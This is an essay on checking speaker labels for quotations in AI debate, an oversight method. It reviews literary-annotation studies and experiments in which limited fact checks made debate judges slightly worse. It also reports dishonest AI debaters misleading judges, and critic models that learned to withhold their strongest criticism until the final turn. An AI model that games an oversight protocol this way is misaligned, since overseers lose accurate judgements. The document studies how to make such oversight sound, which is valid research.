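*Baselines for Detection and Classification of Discourse Presentation in English Narrative* (Di Polo, Ocal and Finlayson, 2026) tested programs that sort clauses into narration, direct speech or writing, direct thought, indirect speech or writing, and indirect thought. A small language model trained for the task had an overall F1 of 88, but only 60 on indirect speech and writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger general model, had an overall F1 of 71 and failed to identify indirect thought.

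Claude's score is surprisingly poor for a sentence type that often contains a word like "believed" or "thought". This may be partly because Claude didn't know the categories well. Literary scholars draw the boundaries in particular places, and the small model had learned them from examples. A label checker would also have an easier job, as with FactBank, because the debater has already chosen the words. Even so, anyone planning to use a general model as a checker should first test it on indirect thought, because good results on dialogue may not carry over.

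### Thoughts in the narrator's grammar

Free indirect discourse, as in "They would drink tomorrow, of course they would", has no reporting verb such as "believed" for a program to search for.

Brunner, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *To BERT or not to BERT*, trained programs to find free indirect speech in German fiction. Their example translates as "He was at a loss. Where should he ever find lunch here?" The character is the one who needs lunch, so the question must be his. Two other clues are that the sentence before it describes his state of mind, and that the German question contains *denn* and *bloß*, which people often add to questions in conversation. A reader can easily combine these clues, but none is reliable alone, because narrators also ask questions and some use a conversational style.

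Brunner and colleagues measured how well people agreed on four ways of presenting speech, thought and writing, and how well their best programs did. In most cases, the programs processed no more than 100 tokens at a time.

| Type | Example | Agreement between people (kappa) | Best program's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | He said, "I'm hungry." | 0.92 | 85 |
| Indirect | He asked where the food was. | 0.73 | 76 |
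| Free indirect | Where should he ever find lunch here? | 0.66 | 59 |
| Reported | He talked about lunch. | 0.49 | 60 |

Annotators agreed less about free indirect discourse than about direct speech, and they agreed least about reported speech. Disagreement about reported speech would rarely affect a voice label, though. "He talked about lunch" is the narrator's statement that a conversation took place, and the annotators only had to decide whether it described enough of an act of speaking to count as reported speech. With free indirect discourse, they can disagree about whether the narrator has stated a fact.

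The program also found only 47% of the free indirect discourse, although 78% of what it flagged was correct. By these figures, it would wrongly flag about 2% of the other text. If a debate used it to check labels, it would seldom reject a correct "narrator report" label, but it would miss more than half of the characters' thoughts that debaters had presented as narration.

The test was small, with 98 examples from 22 excerpts of cheap popular novels, and only one person marked the answers. Free indirect discourse may also be easier to spot in popular novels than in the work of a writer like Virginia Woolf. Brunner and colleagues found many of their training examples with the help of earlier programs, so they warn that the data probably omits examples those programs missed. A program trained on it would have had less chance to learn the subtle cases.

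Progress since then has been uneven. An earlier program, described by Brunner, Tu and colleagues in *Deep learning for free indirect representation*, had an F1 between 45 and 50. A newer German program, *ModernGBERT Redewiedergabe Tagger*, separates speech from thought, and its documentation gives an F1 of 96 for direct speech, 73 for free indirect speech and 45 for free indirect thought. The last figure seems to be based on only 251 tokens, perhaps seven or eight passages of the usual length, so a few different examples could change it a lot. The three programs were also tested differently. None is a large general model, the kind that would probably check labels in an AI debate. Such a model might do much better, particularly if it could see more of the story.

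More text doesn't always help people identify the speaker. *Says Who?* (2024) asked annotators a closely related question, whether a passage presents events from a character's viewpoint or from outside. Their agreement was 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They struggled to decide whether descriptions of the surroundings reflected a character's view or an external observer's.

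In one difficult passage, a character called Trisha climbs over a tree that has recently come down. The line "'fallen' was really the wrong word" could be Trisha correcting herself or the narrator choosing words carefully. If the question is what happened to the tree, the speaker may not matter, because Trisha is standing next to it and has no obvious reason to deceive herself. The speaker matters more in Harlan's case, because he can't know whether there will be water tomorrow and badly wants there to be.

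When it matters whose voice a line is in and the nearby text doesn't settle it, the debaters may find better evidence elsewhere in the story. For a debater who claims that Harlan's crew found water, quoting the next chapter, which shows whether the crew drink, would be more useful than arguing for three rounds that "They would drink tomorrow" is the narrator's promise.

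## Deciding whether a narrator can be trusted

Harlan's story has a third-person narrator, so if a debater proved that "They would drink tomorrow" was the narrator's own sentence, the judge could probably believe it. But when the narrator is a character, a sentence correctly labelled "narrator report" can still be false.

In Ambrose Bierce's story "The Realm of the Unreal", the narrator gives a lift to a magician called Dr Dorrimore, who turns out to be staying at the same hotel in Auburn. The woman the narrator loves arrives unexpectedly, and he spends a few happy weeks with her. One night he sees her with Dorrimore near a graveyard, springs at them, and wakes up the next morning in his room, covered in bruises. When he asks about her, he learns that she has never been to Auburn. He later reads that Dorrimore hypnotises whole audiences and claims he can keep a susceptible person deluded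 for years.

A debater arguing that she did visit Auburn could quote the narrator's account of her arrival. The quote would match the text, the speaker label would be right, and the narrator wouldn't be lying. A second label could mark whether the narrator is reliable, but somebody would have to check that too. The best evidence on how hard this would be comes from Brei and colleagues, who had both people and models classify unreliable narrators.

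### Three kinds of unreliability

Brei and colleagues built TUNA (Texts with Unreliable Narrators), a dataset of 817 short first-person texts: 499 excerpts from fiction, 106 blog posts, 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 100 hotel reviews. Ten annotators who had or were studying for English literature degrees checked each text for three kinds of unreliability described by the literary scholar Per Krogh Hansen.

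Intra-narrational unreliability means signs of doubt in how the narrator tells the story, such as hedging, rambling, sounding defensive or admitting to a poor memory. One excerpt begins "This is written from memory, unfortunately", and the narrator explains that the notes and pictures are lost.

Inter-narrational unreliability involves a second point of view. In one of Brei and colleagues' examples, the narrator is about to accept an "incredible" offer from a firm called Henry's when he overhears a judge call its men scammers. The second point of view can also belong to the narrator's past self. Another narrator recalls that he "used to be a crazy man" and adds "those were good times", so he doesn't seem to have changed.

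Inter-textual unreliability means the narrator resembles a familiar type of character. The types are the naïf, who doesn't understand what is going on around him; the madman, whose emotions overwhelm him; the pícaro, a rogue who justifies his own tricks; and the clown, who inverts the accepted version of events. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a naïf who thinks he "had done wrong" by not giving up Jim, a man escaping from slavery.

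A judge can believe Huck Finn when he says he got back on the raft, but not when he says that protecting Jim was wrong. A single reliability label for the whole book would hide this difference.

Some of TUNA's labels would make a judge distrust good evidence. One reviewer complained about weak coffee and a dimly lit fitness room at a Chicago hotel that a friend had recommended. The annotators labelled the friend as contradicting the narrator, although the review doesn't say what the friend thought of the coffee. In another text, a traveller shouts at a Frenchman about a missing trunk, and the annotators marked a defensive tone and a digression. The trunk may well be missing despite those labels, and because the passage reads like dialogue, the right voice label may be character speech.

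Brei and colleagues left fake hotel reviews out of TUNA, but the annotators still found signs of doubt in 52 of the 100 real reviews and in 60% of all the texts. People who write "I think" or "maybe" are often just being careful.

### How long the annotators took

The annotators spent about five minutes on each text. The texts average only about 175 words, which takes less than a minute to read, so most of that time went on deciding how to classify them. At least two people classified each text. Their kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.75 for signs of doubt, 0.71 for a second point of view and 0.73 for character types. Annotators agreed about equally well on indirect speech in Brunner and colleagues' German fiction.

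When two annotators disagreed, they discussed the text by video call or in detailed messages and tried to agree on a label. If they couldn't, a third annotator considered their arguments and decided. These discussions took about 2 minutes for simple texts and 15 to 20 minutes for texts with very complicated narrators. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read a story from Khan and colleagues' debates in about 21 minutes, so settling a hard case could take almost as long as reading the story.

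The annotators also had no reason to defend a bad label. Debaters who must argue for one side would probably concede less often, so a third person would have to settle more of their disputes.

### How well the models did

Brei and colleagues tested six language models, some with examples or extra training. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. The last column of the table gives the score of a program that ignores the text and always chooses the most common answer, which can be calculated from the number of texts with each label.

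| Kind of unreliability | Possible answers | Best average score | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of doubt in the telling | 2 | 63.9 | 40.5 |
| Second point of view | 3 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| Familiar character type | 5 | 30.8 | 11.1 |

Brei and colleagues conclude that character types are the hardest for models. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) takes this to mean that the most demanding kind of unreliability depends on knowledge from outside the text. That may be true, but scores also usually fall when models have more answers to choose from. The best models beat the fixed answer by about 20 points on character types and by only 10 on a second point of view.

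The weak result on a second point of view matters more for debate, because an opponent can quote a character who contradicts the narrator. The models often predicted that another character would contradict the narrator when none did. They also marked hedging where the annotators found none, and tended to label narrators as madmen for describing their emotions.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to have no published TUNA scores. The leading models of 2026 would probably do much better, but only testing would show by how much.

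### Narrators exposed at the end

No text in TUNA is longer than 1,050 tokens, and the fiction excerpts average 194. The annotators had to judge each text on its own, so "reliable" means only that they found no sign of unreliability in it. An excerpt from the happy weeks in Auburn could easily have been labelled reliable.

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, tested how well three models summarized whole stories. Nine writers supplied 25 unpublished stories of up to 9,900 tokens, and each rated the models' summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4. Ten of the stories had unreliable narrators, and all three models scored lower on those. GPT-4 averaged 3.28, compared with 3.45 on the other stories, and Claude 2.1 averaged 2.89, compared with 3.29. These are small differences between small groups of stories, and the models are now very old.

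In one story, a narrator who says he wants a "small, normal life" describes a woman he has met: "I think she's just like me. She loves traveling". GPT-4's summary said that the two shared a desire for a simple life. This mistakenly presented the narrator's opinion of the woman as fact, though nothing else in the story supported it.

A model may also detect a contradiction and then lose track of it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested whether six models could recognise incoherent stories. The models' internal representations differed clearly between coherent and incoherent stories at the point where the incoherence appeared, but the difference had largely disappeared by the end. The models' answers also missed contradictions that were detectable in these representations. An unreliable narrator isn't the same as an incoherent story, but a checker should probably ask a model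 whether two particular passages conflict, rather than ask at the end whether anything in the story was wrong.

In Gene Wolfe's story "Suzanne Delage" (1980), those passages are more than 1,500 words apart. The whole story is only about 2,200 words long, but that is nearly three times TUNA's limit. The narrator says he has lived his whole life in the same town as Suzanne Delage "without ever meeting her". In the final lines, he admires a girl of about fifteen in the street and asks a friend's wife who she is. The friend's wife replies, "But of course you know whose she is, don't you?" and explains that the girl looks just like her mother, Suzanne Delage, did at that age.

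Suppose the question is whether the narrator ever met Suzanne. One debater quotes a narrator report, "without ever meeting her". The other quotes character speech from the friend's wife, who has known the narrator all her life, seems to have no reason to lie, and takes it for granted that he knows what Suzanne looked like. The narrator has also admitted that if he ever danced with Suzanne, "no slightest trace remains" in his memory. The character speech is therefore good evidence against the narrator report.

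In "Suzanne Delage", a three-page check window like the NSDA's, centred on the narrator's claim, would end well before the friend's wife speaks. The program that checks quotations could show the judge a story's last page whenever a debater challenges the narrator. This would add about a minute of reading and show the judge how "Suzanne Delage" ends, but it would miss cases where the evidence against the narrator appears halfway through.

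Even the whole story doesn't settle the question. The friend's wife might simply assume that everyone from the local high school remembers Suzanne. *Interpreting ‘Suzanne Delage’ as Dracula* reports that readers have suggested explanations ranging from cloning to a joke with no solution. Its own theory is that Suzanne was the narrator's fiancée, that a vampire took her, and that hypnosis made him forget her. The theory is ingenious, but it relies heavily on comparisons with Bram Stoker's novel, and a judge could not check those comparisons against Wolfe's text.

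Khan and colleagues would probably have excluded this question, since they kept only questions that readers agreed were unambiguous. Their results therefore provide little evidence about debates in which careful readers of the whole text still disagree about the narrator.

### Who has to prove it

Brei and colleagues assume that a narrator is reliable until the text suggests otherwise, a rule they take from the critic Kathleen Wall. In a debate, this would put the burden of proof on whoever claims the narrator is unreliable. The debater who denies that the woman visited Auburn would have to quote the passage in which the narrator learns that she was never there.

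Trusting the narrator is a sensible default, because the debater hurt by the narrator's claim has a reason to search the story for contradictions. The opposite rule would require a debater to show that nothing in the story undermines the narrator, which nobody could do with a few short quotations. The drawback of the default is that if an honest debater misses the passage that contradicts the narrator, the judge will believe something false.

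A single sign of doubt shouldn't be enough to shift the burden of proof, because debaters could then challenge more than half the narrators in TUNA for saying "maybe". The challenger should have to quote something that bears on the disputed claim. For example, the narrator who lost the notes may be wrong about the layout of a garden, but that is a poor reason to doubt that the garden existed.

A model judge may already favour the person telling the story. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave models ambiguous social situations, some in the first person and some in the third. The models adopted the teller's view in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an instruction to trust narrators could make the judge too trusting.

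In 33 of the 36 first-person cases, the models also wrote "maybe" or "possibly" while building the whole answer around one interpretation. A judge can therefore write "the narrator may be mistaken" without having taken the challenge into account. Asking for its confidence in each answer before and after the challenge would be a better test.

### What an unreliable narrator can still establish

A successful challenge doesn't prove the narrator's claim is false. Historians often have to work with biased sources, and Baruch Halpern named one method for doing so after the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. The king's annals present burning a grain field as conquering a whole territory, so Halpern asks what the king must have done, at minimum, to make the claim. He assumes something happened, because the king's audience would have known if nothing had.

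Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) express this idea mathematically in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*. They write *s* → *s′* if a speaker could claim *s′* when the truth is *s*. A listener who hears *s′* can rule out every state with no arrow to *s′*.

Suppose there could be no water under Harlan's river bed, a little, or plenty. If the crew are about to dig, Harlan might say "plenty" when there is only a little, but he would hardly dare to say it when there is none. His claim would then rule out a dry bed, even if he exaggerates. If he expects nobody to dig, he could say "plenty" in all three cases, so his claim would rule out nothing. The narrator's remark that he "hoped they would not ask to see it" suggests that he fears what they would find, but the judge can't quite tell from it whether he expects them to dig.

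The same reasoning applies to a narrator who is sincerely mistaken. Bierce's narrator would describe the woman's arrival whether she came or Dorrimore made him imagine it, so his account can't show that she came. It is still excellent evidence of what he believed, and a judge would need it to understand why he sprang at Dorrimore.

Since a narrator's reliability depends so much on the question, debaters shouldn't have to attach a reliability label to every narrator report. They could instead state whether the narrator is a person in the story. The program could usually check this by looking for "I" outside quotation marks, though a narrator may go many pages without using it. The judge would then know when a challenge to the narrator is worth considering, and the opponent could make the challenge with a quotation.

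## What a judge does with a claim that has been checked

A checker could correctly label "There is water under us, plenty of it" as character speech, and the judge could still decide that there is water. The case for voice labels assumes that judges do better when they have more correct information. In 2026 two researchers tested a similar assumption by letting the judges of AI debates check a few facts. In most of their tests, a small number of checks made the judges slightly worse.

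Maiorino, in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, reports most of this work, which grew out of a pilot by his collaborator.

### A judge with a few questions to ask

For the pilot, the collaborator had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds. There were 106 questions about these worlds, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the Compact learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

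Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge never saw the description, but it could have another copy of Llama check whether the text supported particular statements in the debate. Each check returned "yes", "no" or "not addressed". There were three debates per question, or 318 in all. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

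| Checks allowed | Larger judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Smaller judge (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

Of the 318 debates, the larger judge got about six wrong with no checks and about 30 wrong with two. Its perfect score with 20 checks means little, because that test used only 39 debates, and at its error rate with no checks it would get all 39 right about half the time. The 318 debates are three attempts at each of 106 questions, so they provide less evidence than 318 separate questions would. The models were small and already old, and the collaborator published the results as an informal post.

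He then read the debates that judges had got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two patterns. Sometimes the checker rejected a true statement by the honest debater. One judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the checker answered "no". At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave it too much weight. In the blockade debate, for instance, a judge might confirm that the Compact lost its supply of tin, which is consistent with either answer. Wrong rejections accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, and irrelevant confirmations for about 80% of the smaller judge's.

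### Two faults in the checker

Maiorino and his collaborator withdrew this explanation of why the judges failed after they went through the code. They found that the program had recorded every "not addressed" as "no" and had garbled almost all of the judges' questions before sending them. The "no" about the penalty may well have been a "not addressed" that the program changed.

The researchers repaired the checker and had models judge the same 318 debates again. Checks still increased the number of wrong verdicts, but only by about half as much as before, and the pilot's apparent recovery in accuracy with more checks disappeared. Each debater in the old debates had also known in advance what the opponent would argue, so the researchers ran new debates.

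| Experiment | Checks | Rise in wrong verdicts (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | a few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Pilot debates, checker repaired | a few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| The new debates, judged again by two models | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, models from 2026 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

The 3.9 in the third row has its own fault, because the program showed each debate twice with the right answer in the same position instead of swapping it. A reanalysis that gave the two positions equal weight put the rise at 4.6 points. Satoshi Kawasaki, an outside reader, checked the calculation on Manifund, the funding website that hosts the project. He found that the 4.6 averages a rise of 1.4 points with the right answer in one position and 7.7 with it in the other. He calculated that the effect would remain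 positive if swapping the positions made the same difference in every debate, but might not if the difference varied a lot.

It is still unclear why accurate checks would do harm. The longer conversation may be part of the reason, since wrong verdicts rose by 1.6 points when the judge went through extra turns that gave it no information, nearly half the rise with the repaired checker. Showing a fresh judge the questions and answers from earlier sessions as a plain table removed much of the harm. Perhaps a judge that has chosen to ask about something then treats the answer as important because it asked. The new debates supported this explanation less clearly, because the table's benefit depended on whether the analysis counted invalid verdicts as wrong or left them out.

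### Stronger judges

The last experiment used new worlds and 1,070 questions, with seven models as judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the right answers and Claude Fable 5.1 for the wrong ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered the judges' questions. The judges were wrong 4.34% of the time with no checks, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. With two checks, the rise in the error rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

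In debates without checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 21% of the time and made roughly 70% of all the mistakes. The other six judges were wrong between 0.2% and 2.9% of the time, so checks could do little to improve their accuracy. Maiorino concludes that a small number of checks can hurt a judge's performance, but mostly when the judge is weak.

Even the 0.77-point effect may not be real. The researchers had planned to stop if the judges made too few mistakes for an effect to show, and a trial run met that condition. They disclosed this, changed the pairing of debaters and continued. A filter meant to stop judges from asking for the answer also worked badly, and about one in ten of the questions it let through broke or may have broken the rule. If those questions changed the verdict in about one session in 400, the effect would vanish. Maiorino calls the result "suggestive, not settled".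 He had not yet published the full report when he gave these figures.

In the same experiment, judges who read only the description of the world were wrong 0.59% of the time, compared with 2.41% for judges who also read the debate. The debate therefore misled some judges who had the facts in front of them. Both results matter for any scheme that keeps the text from the judge.

### From checked facts to checked labels

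A mark showing that a voice label has passed a check could mislead a judge in the same two ways. Nobody seems to have tested this, so it is only an analogy.

A checker might fail to confirm a correct label. Suppose the honest debater labels "They would drink tomorrow, of course they would" as Harlan's thought. The checker can't tell whose words these are, so the judge sees "not confirmed". The judge could easily think the debater was wrong, or even lying, and conclude that the narrator has promised water. The pilot's program made the same mistake when it turned "not addressed" into "no". Such cases would be common in free indirect discourse. It would be safer to tell the judge that the sentence could be either Harlan's or the narrator's.

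A correct label can also be irrelevant. The debater who says there is water could quote "Harlan looked at the dry bed" as a narrator report and "There is water under us" as Harlan's speech. Both labels would pass, and a careless judge would count two ticks in favour of water. The judge in the Tangier debate similarly trusted the highlighting of a quotation. A tick beside "narrator report" might be even more persuasive, since readers usually believe narrators. But Bierce's narrator describes a visit that never took place, and every sentence of that description would get a tick if it were labelled as a narrator report.

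Labels may do less harm. A program could check every quotation before the judge starts reading, so the judge would not give too much weight to questions it had chosen to ask, and no extra conversation would be needed. However, a judge that chooses its own questions can at least ask about something relevant.

The possible benefit is also small. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong in Khan and colleagues' final trial. If confusion about who was speaking caused a tenth of those mistakes, which is a guess, perfect labels would lower the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. A side effect of 0.77 points would cancel well over half of that gain, and one of 3 or 4 points would make the labels do more harm than good.

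### How much a source label changes a judgement

Labels can help only if judges take them into account, and models do respond to being told who said something. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, in the same wording each time, under ten conditions. In one, it saw no author. In the others, it was told that the author was, for example, "a person", "a person from China" or a particular AI model.

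Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. When the statements supposedly came from a person in China, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on politics and international relations. On those same subjects, Grok 2's fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant.

One statement argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent country. Deepseek gave it 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The label had led it to rate whether the view was expected from that author, when it should have rated the argument. A debate judge could make a similar mistake by dismissing a detective's solution because it is labelled "character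 speech". However, the experiment used early-2025 models, and political opinions have no answer key, so it shows that labels change ratings but not that they make verdicts less accurate.

People don't always respond to a label so strongly. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people a short story online and introduced it as based on either true or fictional events. They found no difference in how people read it. Earlier experiments had found that people read factual texts faster and remember the situations in them better, but most had compared "newspaper" with "literature", which changes more than one of the reader's expectations. A bare label may have less effect. Still, a judge could read two passages in the same way and believe only one of them.

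Psychologists have also studied how fiction affects what readers believe about the real world, and they often explain the effect by source monitoring, which means keeping track of where a memory came from. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a review of this research, objects that remembering the source isn't enough, because one source can contain both fact and fiction. A children's book may use a talking animal to teach real biology. Harlan's speeches could likewise mix lies about water with accurate remarks about the weather, and a judge who remembered only that Harlan was speaking could not tell them apart.

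More specific information about the speaker does seem to help. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (2020) used 36 short stories about everyday situations that described the main character either as an expert, such as a mineralogist, or as someone with little relevant knowledge, such as a pool attendant. Students then rated how plausible the stories were. As the title indicates, the character's credibility affected how they assessed implausible information. The descriptions gave them an idea of what the speaker was likely to know, which the label "character speech" doesn't do. "Harlan, speaking to his crew before anyone has dug" would be a better label, though a debater could slant such a description, so somebody would have to check it.

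### Telling judges what a label means

Judges may be able to learn to use labels properly, since warnings help people resist the misinformation effect in experiments. This effect occurs when someone sees an event, hears a misleading account of it and later remembers the false details as real. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) describes many kinds of warning that reliably weaken it. People may be told that misinformation may be present, or that its source is incompetent or untrustworthy, and revealing the real purpose of the study is especially effective. A warning can work even after people have heard the false account, so a debate judge might benefit from one just before the verdict. But a judge who has never read the story can't go back to their own memory of it, as the people in these experiments can with the event they saw.

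Instructions have had mixed results with models. Khan and colleagues' judge began to distrust unverified quotations after they rewrote its instructions, and Nguyen and Salim got better answers about beliefs by telling models not to check the facts. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) reports five large experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. The order and labels of the items biased the answers, and telling the models that both were random did not reduce either bias.

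Those labels were arbitrary and the models only had to ignore them, while a judge has to use a voice label. The wording of the instructions may also explain the difference. Brucks and Toubia told the models a fact about the labels and left them to work out what followed, whereas Nguyen and Salim told them what not to do. A debate judge may therefore need more than being told that a tick confirms only who is speaking. It could also be told to consider, for each quotation, what the answer would be if the speaker were wrong.

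Better instructions may not help a judge that is too weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and maths problems. Debate produced better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these problems depended on who was speaking in a text, but a judge that can't follow an argument probably won't make good use of a footnote to it.

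Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had people assess an AI system's answers. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in those answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried two simple oversight procedures, which gave no overall advantage, but they caution that this is little evidence about oversight in general. A human judge who sees a row of checked labels might also become more confident without becoming more accurate, so an experiment should record confidence as well as verdicts.

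Such an experiment could reuse the debate transcripts that Khan and colleagues or Michael and colleagues released. Researchers could show judges versions with no labels, with correct speaker labels, and with ticks that confirm only the wording of a quotation. If ticks that carry no new information changed the verdicts, the judges would be responding to the tick itself rather than to who is speaking.

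## A worked protocol: labels, checking costs and disputes

An experiment with voice labels would need rules about who supplies a label, who checks it and what happens when the debaters disagree. The rules below are an untested illustration.

1. A debater who quotes the text also gives the quotation's location, a voice label that names the speaker, and the words in the text that justify the label.
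2. A program matches the quotation and the justifying words against the text, and restores any quotation marks the debater left out.
3. In the next turn, the opponent accepts the label or challenges it. A challenge has to propose a different label and quote words that support it.
4. If there is a challenge, a checker (a model or a person) reads the check window and both debaters' justifying words, then answers "right", "wrong" or "unclear".
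5. The judge sees each label in plain words, such as "Harlan, speaking to his crew", with a note of any dispute and how it ended.

The location matters when the same words appear twice in a text. The justifying words may lie outside the check window, because a character's name can come two pages before the "she" that refers to her. The program therefore shows the checker those words with a line or two on either side. The checker never sees the question the debaters are arguing about. Nguyen and Salim's models did worse at reporting a belief when they considered whether it was true, and a checker that knew the question might do the same.

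The deadline in step 3 stops a debater from saving a challenge until nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former school debater, describes this problem in a recent project where critic models learned to hold back their most valuable criticism of another model's proposal until the final turn. In policy debate, the American format that the post recommends studying, debaters cannot introduce new arguments in the last four speeches. An AI debate could similarly ban new quotations from its last round, so that the opponent always has a turn to challenge a label.

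The instructions should also tell debaters that they can accept a label without conceding the debate. For example, a debater can agree that Harlan said something and still argue that he was lying. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement, and a model with an instruction like that might challenge every label to be safe.

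### Harlan's two sentences

Suppose again that the question is whether there is water under the river bed. The debater arguing for "yes" quotes "There is water under us, plenty of it", labels it as Harlan's speech, and gives "he told the crew" as justification. The program finds both quotations. The opponent accepts the label, so the checker has nothing to read, and the opponent can use its turn to quote "hoped they would not ask to see it".

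If the debater had labelled the line a narrator report, the opponent could have challenged the label by quoting "he told the crew". The checker would have needed only that sentence to reject it.

Labels for narrator reports are harder to justify, even when they are right. "He told the crew" shows that Harlan is speaking, but no words in the passage show that "Harlan looked at the dry bed" belongs to the narrator. Readers infer it because there are no quotation marks and no verb such as "thought". The protocol therefore has to let debaters leave the justification blank for a narrator report, but a debater can use this exemption to pass off a character's thought as narration.

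The debater arguing for "yes" might try this with "They would drink tomorrow, of course they would." The opponent challenges the label and proposes "Harlan's thought" instead, quoting "of course they would" because it sounds like a man reassuring himself. Finding no other evidence in the passage, the checker answers "unclear". The judge then reads that the sentence could be the narrator's promise or a character's hope.

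A checker that had to pick one speaker would probably name Harlan. It might be right, but the judge would not know how close the decision was. Even if the checker named the narrator, that would help the "yes" side less than it seems to, because the crew could drink tomorrow from a barrel.

### What the checking costs

Checking *k* quotations, with a window of *w* tokens for each, means reading *k* × *w* tokens. If the whole text is *L* tokens long, checking takes less reading only when *k* is less than *L* / *w*. If the opponent challenges one label in five (an invented rate) and the checker reads only those windows, the limit on *k* rises to 5*L* / *w*.

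| Window | Labels checked | Limit for a 5,000-token story | Limit for a 150,000-token novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | All | 2.5 quotations | 75 quotations |
| 500 tokens | All | 10 | 300 |
| 2,000 tokens | One in five | 12.5 | 375 |
| 500 tokens | One in five | 50 | 1,500 |

If each debater used two quotations in each of three rounds, there would be 12 to check. Checking them all with the larger window would take 24,000 tokens, nearly five times the length of the short story. The smaller window would take 6,000, still more than the story. For the novel, the same checks would equal 16% of the text with the larger window and 4% with the smaller.

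When windows overlap, the formula overstates how much a checker must read. Debaters arguing about the two strangers in Tangier would quote lines from the same short conversation, and one window would cover all of those lines. Michel and colleagues save time by finding the speakers of all the quotations in a window at once. A checker that read each stretch of text only once would read, at most, the whole text.

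For a short story, the checker might as well read everything once and then check all the labels. Windows are worth using for a novel or a long report, where a limit on challenges would also keep the amount of reading predictable. With two challenges per debater and the larger window, the checker would never read more than 8,000 tokens, or about 5% of the novel, however many quotations the debaters used.

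### Ten labels at once

A checker that is usually right about one label can still be unlikely to get every label in a debate right. If it is right with probability *a* and its mistakes are independent, it gets ten labels right with probability *a*¹⁰. Michel and colleagues' program was 89.3% accurate on implicit quotations, where the narrator doesn't introduce the speaker, which would give it about a 32% chance of getting ten right. It was 99.3% accurate on lines where the narrator names the speaker, which would give it about a 93% chance. Cutting the window from 2,000 tokens to 500 lowers the 32% chance to about 25%.

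Real mistakes are probably not independent. A program that miscounts the turns in a conversation may swap the speakers of several lines in a row, so its mistakes would cluster and more debates would have none. But a dishonest debater can choose to quote lines that the program tends to get wrong.

*LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in summaries of novels, shows mistakes adding up in this way. In one method, the models compared small pieces of a summary with matching windows of the novel, and the summary passed only if every piece did. With 64,000 tokens of a novel, this method cut DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes on each piece, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 83%.

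Checking only the challenged labels avoids many false alarms. Suppose debaters label 95 of 100 quotations correctly, and a checker with 89.3% accuracy checks them all. It will wrongly reject about ten of the correct labels and catch four or five of the incorrect ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections will be mistakes. If it checks only challenged labels, and half of those are wrong, only about one rejection in ten will be a mistake. This works only if opponents mostly challenge labels that are wrong, so the protocol has to give them a reason to be selective.

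### Whose reading is saved?

Both debaters already have the whole text. In a debate about a 150,000-token novel, they have read 300,000 tokens between them before anyone checks a label. Having a third model read the novel would add another 150,000, which costs money but is hardly prohibitive.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need seven and a half hours to read the whole novel, which is about 112,500 words long. Reading twelve windows of 500 tokens would take 18 minutes, and twelve of 2,000 tokens would take 72 minutes. The person would also have to decide on each label, which took Brei and colleagues' annotators longer than reading did.

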